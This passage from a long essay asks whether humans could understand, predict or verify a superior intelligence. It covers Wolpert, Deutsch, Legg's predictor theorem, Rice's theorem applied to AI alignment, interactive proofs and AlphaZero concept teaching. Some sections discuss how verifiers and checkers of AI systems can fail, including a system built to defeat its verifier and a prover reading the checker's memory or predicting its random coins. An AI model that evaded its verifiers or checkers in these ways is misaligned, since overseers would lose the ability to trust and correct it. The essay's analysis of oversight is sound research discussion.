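The reasoning is valid, but it assumes from the start that there are such abilities. A visitor 100,000 years ago could have used it to conclude that humans would never do particle physics, because particle physics doesn't help anyone avoid predators. Wolpert recognizes this difficulty and suggests that people got so far because tools for thinking, such as writing, led to better technology, which led to better tools for thinking. But he suspects that this loop only enlarged the abilities humans already had and added no new kinds. If so, the progress from hunting to quantum theory, which looks vast to us, might be trivial compared with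 what lies beyond it.

That is possible. But if the abilities needed for quantum theory were a by-product of abilities that were useful on the savannah, other abilities may have been too, and the cost argument can't establish how many.

Wolpert also looks at all the kinds of mental ability that living species have between them, such as sensing, remembering and planning. Mass extinctions aside, he thinks this collection has never shrunk, and that any one species has only a small part of it. If it keeps growing, future organisms will have kinds of ability that nothing alive today has. But a collection that never loses anything can only grow, so its growth, like a passive trend, doesn't show which abilities will come next or whether they will help in understanding the universe. Also, no one knows which abilities disappeared with extinct animals.

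### A million species and Laplace's rule

Wolpert adds a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Every other species we can judge lacks some ability needed to fully understand reality, because parts of human science are beyond all its members. Humans are the one species we can't judge. He treats the others as data and infers that humans probably lack some such ability too. His reasoning is similar to the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

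Let *p* be the unknown proportion of species that lack full understanding, and suppose that at the start every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If all *n* species examined so far lack it, the chance that the next one does too is

$$P = \frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Wolpert mentions billions of species but does no calculation. For a million species, the rule gives a probability of 1,000,001/1,000,002, which leaves humans about one chance in a million of being the exception.

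The same rule would make it 99.9999 per cent certain that humans have no written mathematics, because a million other species have none. The rule fails because it assumes that nothing we know distinguishes the next case from the earlier ones. Humans do differ from other species in the relevant respect, since Wolpert finds those species deficient by comparing them with human science. Having some science doesn't mean humans can complete it, so they may still have limits, but the number of other species that fall short is poor evidence of those limits.

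The species aren't independent cases either. Biologists have named some 400,000 species of beetle, and all of them inherited small brains from the same ancestors, so they amount to something closer to one observation than to 400,000. The answer changes a great deal with the group one compares humans with:

| Comparison group | Other members, all lacking full understanding | Chance that humans lack it too |
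|---|---|---|
| All species | 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |
| Lineages that evolved complex thought separately, such as crows, parrots, octopuses, elephants and dolphins | 5 | 86% |
| Species that build up a science | 0 | 50% |

The last figure is what the rule gives when there is no evidence. Choosing between the rows means deciding whether a species that can do science has crossed a threshold that separates it from other species, which is the point in dispute. Laplace warned that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident that it will rise tomorrow than his formula implies.

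### Mathematics in the form of speech

Wolpert's most original argument concerns the form of mathematics. Physicists state their theories in mathematics, and a mathematical proof is a finite series of strings such as "1 + 1 = 2", each made of symbols from a limited set. Human speech has the same form, and mathematical textbooks grew out of letters between scholars. Some writers think it wonderfully lucky that language can capture formal logic and, with it, the laws of nature. Wolpert replies that an ant might be equally pleased to find that it could express the rules of the universe in chemical trails.

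Wolpert is just as suspicious of elegance. Category theory describes nearly every field of mathematics in terms of objects and arrows between them, and many mathematicians find this beautiful. Wolpert points out that this simplicity may reflect the simplicity of the people who made the mathematics. There may be truths whose proofs would have infinitely many steps, or would run continuously instead of in separate steps. Mathematicians do study infinitely long sentences, but they define and discuss them in finite ones. Wolpert thinks they can refer to such things without grasping them.

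Being able to point to something may be enough to understand it, though. Nobody can write out all the digits of π, yet a short definition lets people calculate as many as they like and prove that the digits never settle into a repeating pattern. Separate symbols are also easier to copy accurately. A smudged letter A is still recognisably an A, so a copyist can restore it, whereas a continuous signal picks up more noise with every copy. The physicist David Deutsch has made this point about computers and genes. Any mind that wanted to preserve a long argument would face the same problem and might solve it the same way.

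Wolpert then asks whether people lack other mental tools as basic as the question. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, responds to chemicals in the water but has no notion of a question, and there may be tools that humans can't conceive of either. He distinguishes this from ordinary ignorance. Nobody will ever know how many cells were in a particular dinosaur that lived where his house now stands, but everyone can understand what is unknown. Gödel's theorems about unprovable statements don't count either, since people can say exactly what they rule out. He also admits that his essay may take entirely the wrong approach, because it is itself a finite string of English sentences, made up largely of questions.

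The paramecium is an extreme case because it has no neurons and may not conceive of anything. It shows that something can lack the idea of a question because it has no mind. Wolpert needs a creature that can ask questions but lacks something equally basic, and humans are the only candidates anyone has studied.

### Asking our successors

Wolpert expects successors with much greater mental abilities within 50 to 100 years. They might be redesigned humans, AI systems or a mixture. He thinks the decisive change will come from networks of AI systems rather than a single powerful one, and he illustrates this with *smart contracts*, which are agreements written as programs that run automatically, usually in public view. Suppose systems A and B are about to enter one. A third system, C, tells A to hand over some money now, or else C will *give* A money after the contract runs. This works as a threat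 because the size of the gift depends on what A does under the contract. B knows this, so it expects A to behave differently and changes its own plans, which can leave A worse off.

Since such contracts can contain any program, no general method can predict what a network of them will do. Wolpert compares this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when simple trading programs took about 1,000 points off the Dow Jones index in minutes and the market recovered almost as fast. He expects eruptions among future AI systems to be far beyond human understanding, and says they may in many ways be intelligences more advanced than our own.

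But if no program can predict the network, the AI systems in it can't either, so this limit doesn't separate higher minds from human ones. People can also understand events they can't predict. Meteorologists understand storms, for example, though nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead. American regulators published an account of the flash crash within five months, though economists still argue about it.

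He does propose ways to find out whether there are parts of reality we cannot conceive. People might build a computer that solved problems no ordinary computer can, or extend their minds with implants and new ways of handling information. They might learn to talk to whales, or make contact with extraterrestrials. Failing that, they could ask their biological descendants or AI systems, perhaps as one of humanity's last acts before extinction.

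Extending our own minds could show that a particular limit wasn't permanent. Asking another mind would give us only testimony. If an AI system answered that there were things humans could never conceive, people couldn't check this by having it explain one of them. They would have to judge the answer by what the system could do.

### Tools that extend the mind

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), two philosophers and a physicist, make the fullest case against "mysterians" such as McGinn and Chomsky. They accuse mysterians of confusing two kinds of failure. The first is a lack of *representational access*, where people never find the correct theory of something. The second is a lack of *imaginative understanding*, where they find the theory but never get an intuitive feel for it. Vlerick and Boudry had drawn much the same distinction in *Psychological Closure Does Not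 Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017).

People can be certain of facts about a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, although hardly anyone can picture one. Moving a square in a direction perpendicular to its surface produces a cube. The corners double from 4 to 8. The edges also double, and each original corner traces one more, which makes 2 × 4 + 4 = 12. Moving the cube in a fourth direction produces a tesseract, with 16 corners and 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges. Similarly, physicists use quantum mechanics to predict experiments with great accuracy, while many of them say that nobody understands it. If humans count as closed to the quantum world, then closure does not prevent successful science. If they don't, then feeling baffled by consciousness is weak evidence that humans are closed to it.

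The mysterians also tend to discuss one brain working alone. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they can detect it with instruments. Nobody can hold the Earth's climate in their head, but people can study it with mathematical models and computers. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited 40,000 years ago and reported that humans would never grasp curved space-time, because they had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity. The report would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since then.

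Boudry and colleagues argue that intuition can also grow, because people build new comparisons on old ones. Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain top, and Ernest Rutherford later used orbits to describe the atom. Experts in quantum mechanics can often sense that an answer is wrong before they calculate it. So Boudry and colleagues expect that people approaching any limit would find each step harder, rather than come to a sudden stop. They conclude that anyone who declares a problem permanently closed to humans must show that no possible combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would bring people closer to a solution.

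Vlerick and Boudry can fairly demand that of McGinn, but their optimism also has gaps. If each new discovery took twice as much work as the one before, a thousandfold increase in scientific effort would bring only about ten more discoveries, which would limit us nearly as much as an absolute barrier. *An Evaluation of McGinn's Thesis of Cognitive Closure* argues against them that having a representation isn't enough, and that real access requires a grasp within the person's own mind.

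AI makes that objection more pressing. Boudry and colleagues count computers among the tools and hold that a community can understand what no member of it does. Suppose an AI system finds a theory, tests it and designs working machines from it, and no person can follow any of this. By Boudry and colleagues' standard, humanity might still have access to that part of the world. They allow that science could go beyond human comprehension in this way, but people who hope to understand a higher intelligence would have failed in the way they feared.

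### Are humans universal explainers?

Deutsch goes further than Boudry and colleagues. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that humans are *universal explainers*, who can in principle understand anything that any mind can. He models this idea on general-purpose computers, each of which can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. He thinks systems often become universal in one small step. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits whose value depends on their position can express any whole number. People could have adopted such digits just to make sums easier and still ended up with a universal system.

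Deutsch believes that human thought made a similar jump when people became able to create explanations. If so, another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with technology. He sees little difference between believing in the supernatural and believing that some things are inexplicable to us but not to a superior being.

If he is right, Wolpert's cost argument fails, because selection could have produced a universal ability as a by-product of a few useful ones. Humans would also belong in a different class from the million other species.

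But a computer can run a program without understanding it. A laptop is as universal as any other computer, yet it explains nothing. People's ability to explain must therefore come from some program in the brain, and Deutsch agrees that nobody yet knows how it works. Alan Turing could prove that a single machine can do the work of all the others because he had defined exactly what such machines do. Nobody has defined explanation that precisely, so its universality remains a conjecture. Deutsch can point to everything people have explained so far, from germs to galaxies, but a mind with a hidden limit would have a similar list, since it could list only what it had managed to explain.

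A difference only in speed and memory can still be very large. If people would need longer than the age of the universe to work through a stronger mind's reasoning, they could not do so in practice, even though they could in principle.

### Recognising a limit from inside

A long record of failure to solve a problem doesn't by itself show that humans can't solve it. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles succeeded. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* considers whether people could instead find the limits of their minds from within and set aside the problems beyond them. McGinn tries to do this for the problem of consciousness. Boudry and colleagues object that he would need to know what consciousness is, how the human mind is made up, and why the mind can't understand consciousness, which is more than his own theory allows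 him to know.

People can sometimes prove what a method can't do. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no procedure with a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts. But he proved it with algebra, which can describe lengths that a compass and ruler can't construct. If a limit applied to human thought as a whole, people would have no second method for describing what lies beyond it.

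Boudry writes in The Conversation that nothing can be said about questions people can't even ask. That is slightly too strong, because people could learn that something exists without learning what it is. A community of blind people could establish that a visitor had a sense they lacked. They could stand at the far end of a field, hold up different numbers of fingers, and find that he named the right number every time. They still wouldn't know what seeing was like.

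Wolpert suggests that some events physicists call random might look orderly to a better mind. If a machine kept predicting such events correctly, people would know that it had grasped something they hadn't. They still couldn't conclude that it was permanently beyond them, because the machine might be a poor teacher, or someone might think of a helpful comparison decades later. Each serious attempt to teach people that failed would make a permanent limit more likely, but no number of failures would prove it.

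## What mathematics proves about predicting and checking a stronger mind

Wantzel could prove a limit on the compass and ruler because he knew exactly what they can do. Nobody can describe human thought that precisely, but mathematicians can define programs, predictions and proofs precisely enough to prove what is possible with them. A higher intelligence that runs on a computer is a program, so these theorems apply to it. How much we can conclude from them about people's chances of understanding it depends largely on each theorem's assumptions.

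### Predicting a better player

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned him down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a far cleverer character would do. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website Yudkowsky contributed to, applies the same idea to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all of its moves.

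The argument is valid, but it rules out only perfect prediction. In a game of 40 moves, someone might correctly predict 38 of a stronger player's moves and lose because of the other two. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the game must be too complicated for perfect play and that the predictor must work without a machine's help, which excludes anyone using an endgame database. The argument also assumes that anyone who knows the right move can make it, which is true of chess but not of tennis.

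The result is much easier to predict than the moves. Chess players have Elo ratings, and if one player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a lead of 800 points, this gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A world champion rated 2,800 should therefore score about 99 points in 100 games against a strong club player rated 2,000. The formula is a statistical model of past results and not a theorem, but nobody who follows chess would bet on the club player.

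In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky used this difference to explain what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is stronger than other grandmasters. An amateur's best guess at the next move is the same whichever of them is playing, but the amateur expects Kasparov to win. Arbital gives a more extreme example, a program called RandomBlue that picks its moves at random, using an amateur's estimated odds of each move Deep Blue might make. The amateur then has identical expectations about either program's next move, but very different expectations about the game's outcome. A surprising move is probably a good one if Deep Blue made it and a blunder if RandomBlue did.

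All of this relies on knowing that Deep Blue's goal is to win. Under the orthogonality thesis, a system's high intelligence doesn't reveal its goals. Arbital suggests that people could infer some things from a system's design. Someone who found an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables could guess that it moved fluids and power efficiently, without knowing what it was for. People could also infer a goal from a system's past results, but this is riskier, because systems with different goals may behave alike until circumstances change.

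### A sequence that defeats its predictor

The year before he and Hutter published their measure of intelligence, Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), asked whether one method could learn to predict everything. He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor sees the sequence so far and guesses the next bit, and it succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data. Even so, every predictor has a sequence on which it is always wrong:

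1. Run the predictor with no data, and make the first bit the opposite of its guess.
2. Run it on that bit, and make the second bit the opposite of its new guess.
3. Carry on in the same way for ever.

Suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. It starts by guessing 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. That leaves a tie, so the cycle repeats and produces 101010…. The predictor gets every bit wrong, even though a child could continue the sequence.

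The program that generates the defeating sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few lines that reverse its guesses. If *K* again stands for the length of the shortest program, then

$$K(\text{sequence}) \le K(\text{predictor}) + c$$

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must therefore have a complexity of about *n* bits or more itself. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would be one of those it was supposed to learn. Legg also showed how to construct predictors only slightly more complex than this minimum.

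A simple predictor can succeed on a much more complex sequence. If a sequence consists of a million random bits followed by endless zeros, the rule "always guess 0" predicts every bit after the first million correctly. So the theorem leaves open whether people can predict a particular AI system, even one more complex than they are.

It also limits what an AI system can predict. If the system tells a woman which hand she is about to raise, she can raise the other one. The system might predict her correctly if it kept its prediction secret, but it can't announce a correct prediction to someone determined to prove it wrong. She only needs to know its guess, so she can do this even if the system is cleverer than she is.

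Complexity is a small obstacle to predicting programs that people could run. Legg proved that one simple predictor can learn any sequence whose first *n* bits some program can write in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough *n*. For 100 bits, that allows about 10³⁰ steps, far more than a useful program needs. But the predictor works by trying an exponentially growing number of programs, so nobody could run it for long, and the difficulty of predicting practical systems is mostly the computing time required.

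Legg's last theorem shows that in any given consistent formal system, once *n* is large enough, no one can prove of any particular predictor that it learns every sequence of up to *n* bits, even though such predictors exist. If someone could, a short program could search through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first suitable one, and print the predictor it describes. The program would need to contain only the rules of the formal system and the number *n*, which takes 20 bits to write down when *n* is 1,000,000. It would then be a short description of a predictor that has no description much shorter than *n* bits, which is a contradiction. Legg estimates that the limit arrives when *n* is around 1,000. Beyond it, people who built an extremely powerful predictor would have to judge its power by testing it.

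### What Rice's theorem leaves open

A program that does the opposite of what a checker predicts also defeats any general method for checking how programs behave. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have. The theorem applies to what a program does, not to how its code is written, so a program can still check whether code is longer than 100 lines.

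*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to AI. Suppose someone writes a verifier that reads the code of any AI system and reports whether all its outputs will be acceptable. An opponent can then build a system that contains the verifier and runs it on the system's own code. The system produces an unacceptable output if the verifier reports that all its outputs will be acceptable, and only acceptable outputs otherwise, so the verifier's report is wrong either way.

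Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that gives the right answer for every program. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, or use a cautious verifier that rejects whatever it can't prove safe. Melo and colleagues therefore want engineers to build AI systems from parts already proved safe, instead of trying to verify a system after it is built. A network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always finishes, so in principle someone could test every possible input. In practice there are too many to test, since an input of 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

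An easier method is to add a filter that checks each output against a rule and replaces any that breaks it with a harmless answer. This guarantees that the system obeys the rule, though Melo and colleagues concede that writing the rule is the main difficulty. The guarantee also weakens if someone runs the network in a loop, as people do with AI agents, because the process might never finish. The researchers would require such systems to stop after a limited number of steps.

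Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a general AI would rewrite itself, so a guarantee about its present version wouldn't be enough. He argues in this preprint that no algorithm can decide, for every system certified safe today, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He infers that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can be permanently certified safe. But this result, like Rice's, rules out only a single method that works for all systems. Engineers could still permit a particular system to make only those changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita is right that such restrictions sacrifice generality, speed or exactness, but the theorem doesn't show how much a system would lose.

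Rice's theorem matters even for programs that aren't intelligent. A few lines of code can test the odd numbers one by one and stop at the first that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as the even number 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. For centuries, mathematicians couldn't determine whether such a program would ever stop. A higher intelligence might find the answer, but like us, it couldn't have a method that works for every program.

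### Yampolskiy's dilemma

Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that a higher intelligence could not explain some of its decisions in a way that is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. If it explains a refusal by citing the two most important facts, the explanation is inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. If it lists all 100 facts and every weight in the network, the explanation is accurate, but no one learns anything from it.

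He supports this with a counting argument. An explanation has to be shorter than a full copy of the system but keep everything relevant to the decision, so he treats explaining as a kind of lossless compression. There are eight three-bit strings but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can give every three-bit string its own shorter description. The same is true for strings of any length.

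The counting argument shows that some strings can't be compressed, but not that an AI system's reasons are among them. A network trained on a world full of patterns isn't a random string, and a full copy of it contains much that is irrelevant to any one decision.

The demand for complete accuracy is also too strict. Suppose, to simplify, that the mortgage system adds up points and approves anyone who reaches zero. An applicant's income and debts contribute −60 points, and the other 98 facts could add at most 30. "Your income and debts ruled you out" is then completely true, although it leaves out 98 facts, because even together they couldn't have changed the answer. If another applicant misses by one point, dozens of facts may matter and a short explanation could mislead. So the dilemma is real for some decisions, but the system's size alone doesn't determine which ones. A real network does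 more than add up points, so it would be harder to establish which facts couldn't have mattered.

Yampolskiy acknowledges that people can't explain themselves by his standard either. He points out that they can't say how they recognise faces, and that patients who have had surgery to separate the halves of their brain make up reasons for what they do. A doctor who blames a fever on an infection doesn't describe every molecule in the patient either. His stronger point is that restricting an AI system to decisions it can explain could make its decisions worse.

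He also claims that people would fail to understand some explanations even if a machine gave them. He expects this to happen with concepts that require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But on the usual IQ scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, or about one person in 10²³, so the absence of such scores has more to do with the size of the population than with the difficulty of any concept.

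Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true statements have no proof. He argues that if explaining a decision means proving it correct, some decisions have no explanation. But explaining why a decision was made doesn't require proving it correct. Even if Gödel's theorem prevents anyone, including the machine, from proving that a decision was the best one, the machine could still report why it made the decision, because it reached that decision in a finite number of steps and could have recorded them all.

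### Following every step

In principle, a person with pencil and paper could go through that record, since Turing modelled his machine on a human clerk who worked that way. Deutsch relies on this universality. A reader's comment on Arbital's page makes a similar objection to Vinge's argument, that someone could work out Deep Blue's moves by hand. They could, but Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, and a person examining one a second would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

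Modern systems calculate far more. A single advanced AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations in a second. A person who did one a second would need

$$\frac{10^{15}}{3.16 \times 10^{7}} \approx 32 \text{ million years,}$$

the lower figure being the number of seconds in a year. Eight billion people could finish in about 35 hours if the work divided perfectly, but each of them would see only 125,000 steps of arithmetic. Many calculations don't divide well anyway, because each step needs the result of the one before. Yampolskiy accepts that people could match any computer if they had infinite time, and rests his case on what they can do in practice.

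Most of these steps would not interest a person, who would prefer a shorter argument for the same conclusion, but there may not be one. No program can calculate, from the length of a theorem, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If a program could, it could also decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit, and Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this. Some short theorems therefore have only proofs that are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime.

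However, that length depends on what the proof may assume. Gödel pointed out, also in 1936, that a stronger set of axioms can make some proofs enormously shorter. So an argument too long to follow today might be short enough for people with stronger axioms.

### Checking an answer without being able to find it

Checking a stronger mind's answer can be much easier than following its reasoning. Computer scientists study this with *interactive proofs*, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker that has little of it and doesn't trust the prover. The checker may ask questions and make random choices.

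Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), give an example with graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs are the same if someone can relabel the points of one to get the other. To show that two graphs are the same, the prover can simply reveal the relabelling. Showing that they differ is harder, because even 20 points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible relabellings, and a list of failures would be far too long to read. The checker can proceed as follows:

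1. Toss a coin in secret to pick one of the two graphs.
2. Relabel its points at random and send the result to the prover.
3. Ask which graph it came from.

Suppose graph A joins four points in a chain, while graph B joins one point to each of the other three. The coin lands on B, and the checker sends the lines 3–1, 3–2 and 3–4. The prover sees that point 3 has three lines, which never happens in a chain, and answers "B". The checker wouldn't need help with graphs this small, but the method is the same for graphs with thousands of points.

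If the two graphs were the same apart from their labels, a relabelled copy could equally well have come from either, so it would contain no information about the coin. However intelligent the prover was, it could only guess, with a one in two chance of being right. Its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For 40 rounds, it would be about one in a trillion.

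The prover mustn't see the coin, though. A higher intelligence might learn the result by reading the checker's memory or predicting a badly designed random-number generator. Goldreich and colleagues mention that researchers can convert any such protocol into one with public coin tosses, but the prover still mustn't be able to predict them.

In 1990, Lund and colleagues and then Adi Shamir established how far the idea extends. The result is usually written

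$$\text{IP} = \text{PSPACE}$$

IP is the set of problems for which a prover can convince such a checker of every correct "yes" answer and has almost no chance of convincing it of a false one. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The commentary *QIP = PSPACE Breakthrough* points out that PSPACE includes strategy games such as chess and Go. Because IP and PSPACE are the same set, aliens with unlimited computing power could prove to us that they played chess perfectly.

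The proof relies on a way to check an enormous sum. Suppose the prover claims that

$$\sum_{x_1=0}^{1}\cdots\sum_{x_{100}=0}^{1} f(x_1,\dots,x_{100}) = S$$

where *f* is a short polynomial formula. The sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 10³⁰, so the checker can't add them up. Instead the prover sends a polynomial *g* in one variable, which is supposed to be the total over all the variables except *x*₁. The checker confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = *S*, picks a random number *r*, and asks the prover to justify the value *g*(*r*) in the same way. That claim has one variable fewer. After 100 rounds no variables remain, and the checker works out a single value of *f* alone.

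If *S* is wrong, the prover has to send a false *g* to pass the first test. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so *g*(*r*) is almost certainly false too, and the prover has to defend a new falsehood. If *d* is 3 and the checker picks each *r* from a trillion possible values, the prover's chance of getting through all 100 rounds is at most about three in ten billion. (The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers small.)

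A weak checker can detect a false claim by a far stronger prover, so a supervisor doesn't have to be a general AI to check a particular claim made by one. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself. That may be true if auditing means certifying everything the AI will ever do.

Such a protocol works only if the prover can solve the problem, and no real machine can play perfect chess from the opening position. People must also be able to state the question exactly. Nobody can write "this policy will make most people better off" as a formula, so no such protocol could check it. Melo and colleagues had the same difficulty when writing the rule for their filter.

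### Convincing people without teaching them

A proof can convince the checker that a claim is true and teach the checker nothing else. Suppose two graphs are the same except for their labels, and the prover wants to show this without revealing the relabelling that matches them. In each round, the prover makes a new scrambled copy, the checker tosses a coin to choose one of the originals, and the prover reveals how the copy matches that one. If the originals didn't match each other, no copy could match both, so the prover would fail at least half the time.

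The checker learns nothing about how the originals match each other, because anyone working alone could produce an equally good record of the conversation by first choosing one of the graphs and then scrambling it. Goldreich and colleagues call a proof *zero-knowledge* if whatever the checker can work out after the conversation, it could also have worked out just from being told that the claim was true.

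Researchers have proved that, if secure encryption is possible, every claim with a short certificate that a computer can quickly check has a zero-knowledge proof. Others later extended this result to everything in IP. The claim that a theorem has a formal proof of at most a thousand pages qualifies, because the proof itself is the certificate. An AI system could therefore convince mathematicians that the theorem was true without showing them any of the proof. In practice, mathematicians would more often ask for the proof and have a computer check every line. They might learn little from reading it, but a zero-knowledge proof guarantees that they would learn nothing except that such a proof exists. So people may be able to check a higher intelligence's results without being able to follow its reasons.

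### Which limits depend on the gap

Legg's theorem, Rice's theorem and the counting argument would hold even if no machine ever became intelligent. They apply to any sufficiently complex program, and also to an AI system that tries to predict or verify another one. Vinge's argument, by contrast, requires one mind to be better than the other. The work needed to follow a computation also rises with the difference in speed, but it is just as great for a large weather forecast as for an intelligent machine.

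Unpredictability isn't a reliable sign of higher intelligence. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a system that is less competent than people overall but could still surprise them, because it searches among options they find hard to think about. To tell such a system from a higher intelligence, people would have to look at how often its surprising strategies succeed.

No theorem here settles whether people could use a higher intelligence's concepts in new cases. Mathematicians would need an exact description of how people learn concepts, and nobody has one. But researchers can take a concept from a machine that plays a game better than any human, try to teach it to strong players, and see whether they then choose better moves.

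## Experiments in teaching people what machines know

Anything people learn from a machine has to fit into a human mind, which can hold very little at once. In a standard experiment, a psychologist shows someone a few coloured squares for about a tenth of a second. About a second later one square reappears, perhaps in a new colour, and the person has to say whether it changed. People rarely make mistakes with two or three squares, but they make more as the number rises.

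The psychologist Nelson Cowan showed how to turn those mistakes into a measure of capacity. Suppose someone remembers *K* of the *N* squares. If the test square is one of those *K*, they know the answer. Otherwise they guess, and they guess "changed" equally often whether it changed or not. Subtracting the false alarms from the correct detections therefore removes the guessing:

$$K = N(H - F)$$

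*H* is the share of real changes a person reports, and *F* is the share of unchanged squares they wrongly report as changed. With eight squares, someone who reports 60 per cent of real changes and wrongly reports 10 per cent of unchanged squares as changed has a capacity of 8 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 4.

In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Cowan compared results from many kinds of experiment. In one, adults played a silent rhyming game while ignoring a voice that read out digits. When the game occasionally stopped, they could recall about three and a half of the latest digits. Cowan concluded that most people can hold three to five items, about four on average. George Miller's earlier figure of seven came from tests in which people could group the items or silently repeat them.

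Understanding an explanation also requires relating the items to one another. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many variables people can relate at once. The participants were academics and graduate students who were used to interpreting data, and they had to complete written descriptions to match bar charts. An easy chart might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for chocolate cake than for carrot cake. Harder charts added variables such as icing, and each new variable doubled the number of bars, from four with two variables to 32 with five. The participants couldn't deal with the variables one at a time, because the effect of each depended on all the others. They were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance.

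### Larger units

These limits apply to the number of units, and a unit can contain a lot. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported on a student who practised recalling digits for more than 230 hours and increased the number he could recall from seven to 79. He was a keen runner and stored many of the digits as race times, so that 3492 became a mile in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. His memory for letters stayed at about six, so practice had made his units larger without increasing the number he could hold.

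Chess players do something similar. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, because the board no longer contained patterns the master knew.

So a limit of four doesn't prevent people from learning a complicated machine concept if they can turn it into a single unit. But the runner already knew about race times, and the master had studied thousands of positions. A concept built from parts that nobody recognises would be much harder to learn.

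### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

*Machine-unique knowledge* is knowledge that an AI system has but no human has yet. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself, and tried to teach what they found to four of the world's best players. They published the final version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

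AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, while a search looks ahead along the promising lines. As the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the layers that the researchers used. They represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, of the same length. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the position a score for that concept. They then solved

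$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

Here *z*⁺ contains the network's numbers at step *t* of the line AlphaZero chose, and *z*⁻ contains those for a worse line from its search. The concept must score at least as high on the chosen line as on the worse one at every step. Keeping the total size of the weights small makes most of them zero, but they can't all be zero, because then the condition would always hold. Suppose a position had only three numbers, 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 2, 1 and 1 in the other. Only the second number differs, so the weights 0, 1 and 0 satisfy the condition. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

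This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to only one position. The researchers narrowed them down in three ways:

- **Difficulty.** They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 Elo points ahead, enough to score about 61 per cent against the other by the usual formula.
- **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
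- **Novelty.** They checked whether they could rebuild a concept's weights more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of what was left.

The last two filters together keep about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

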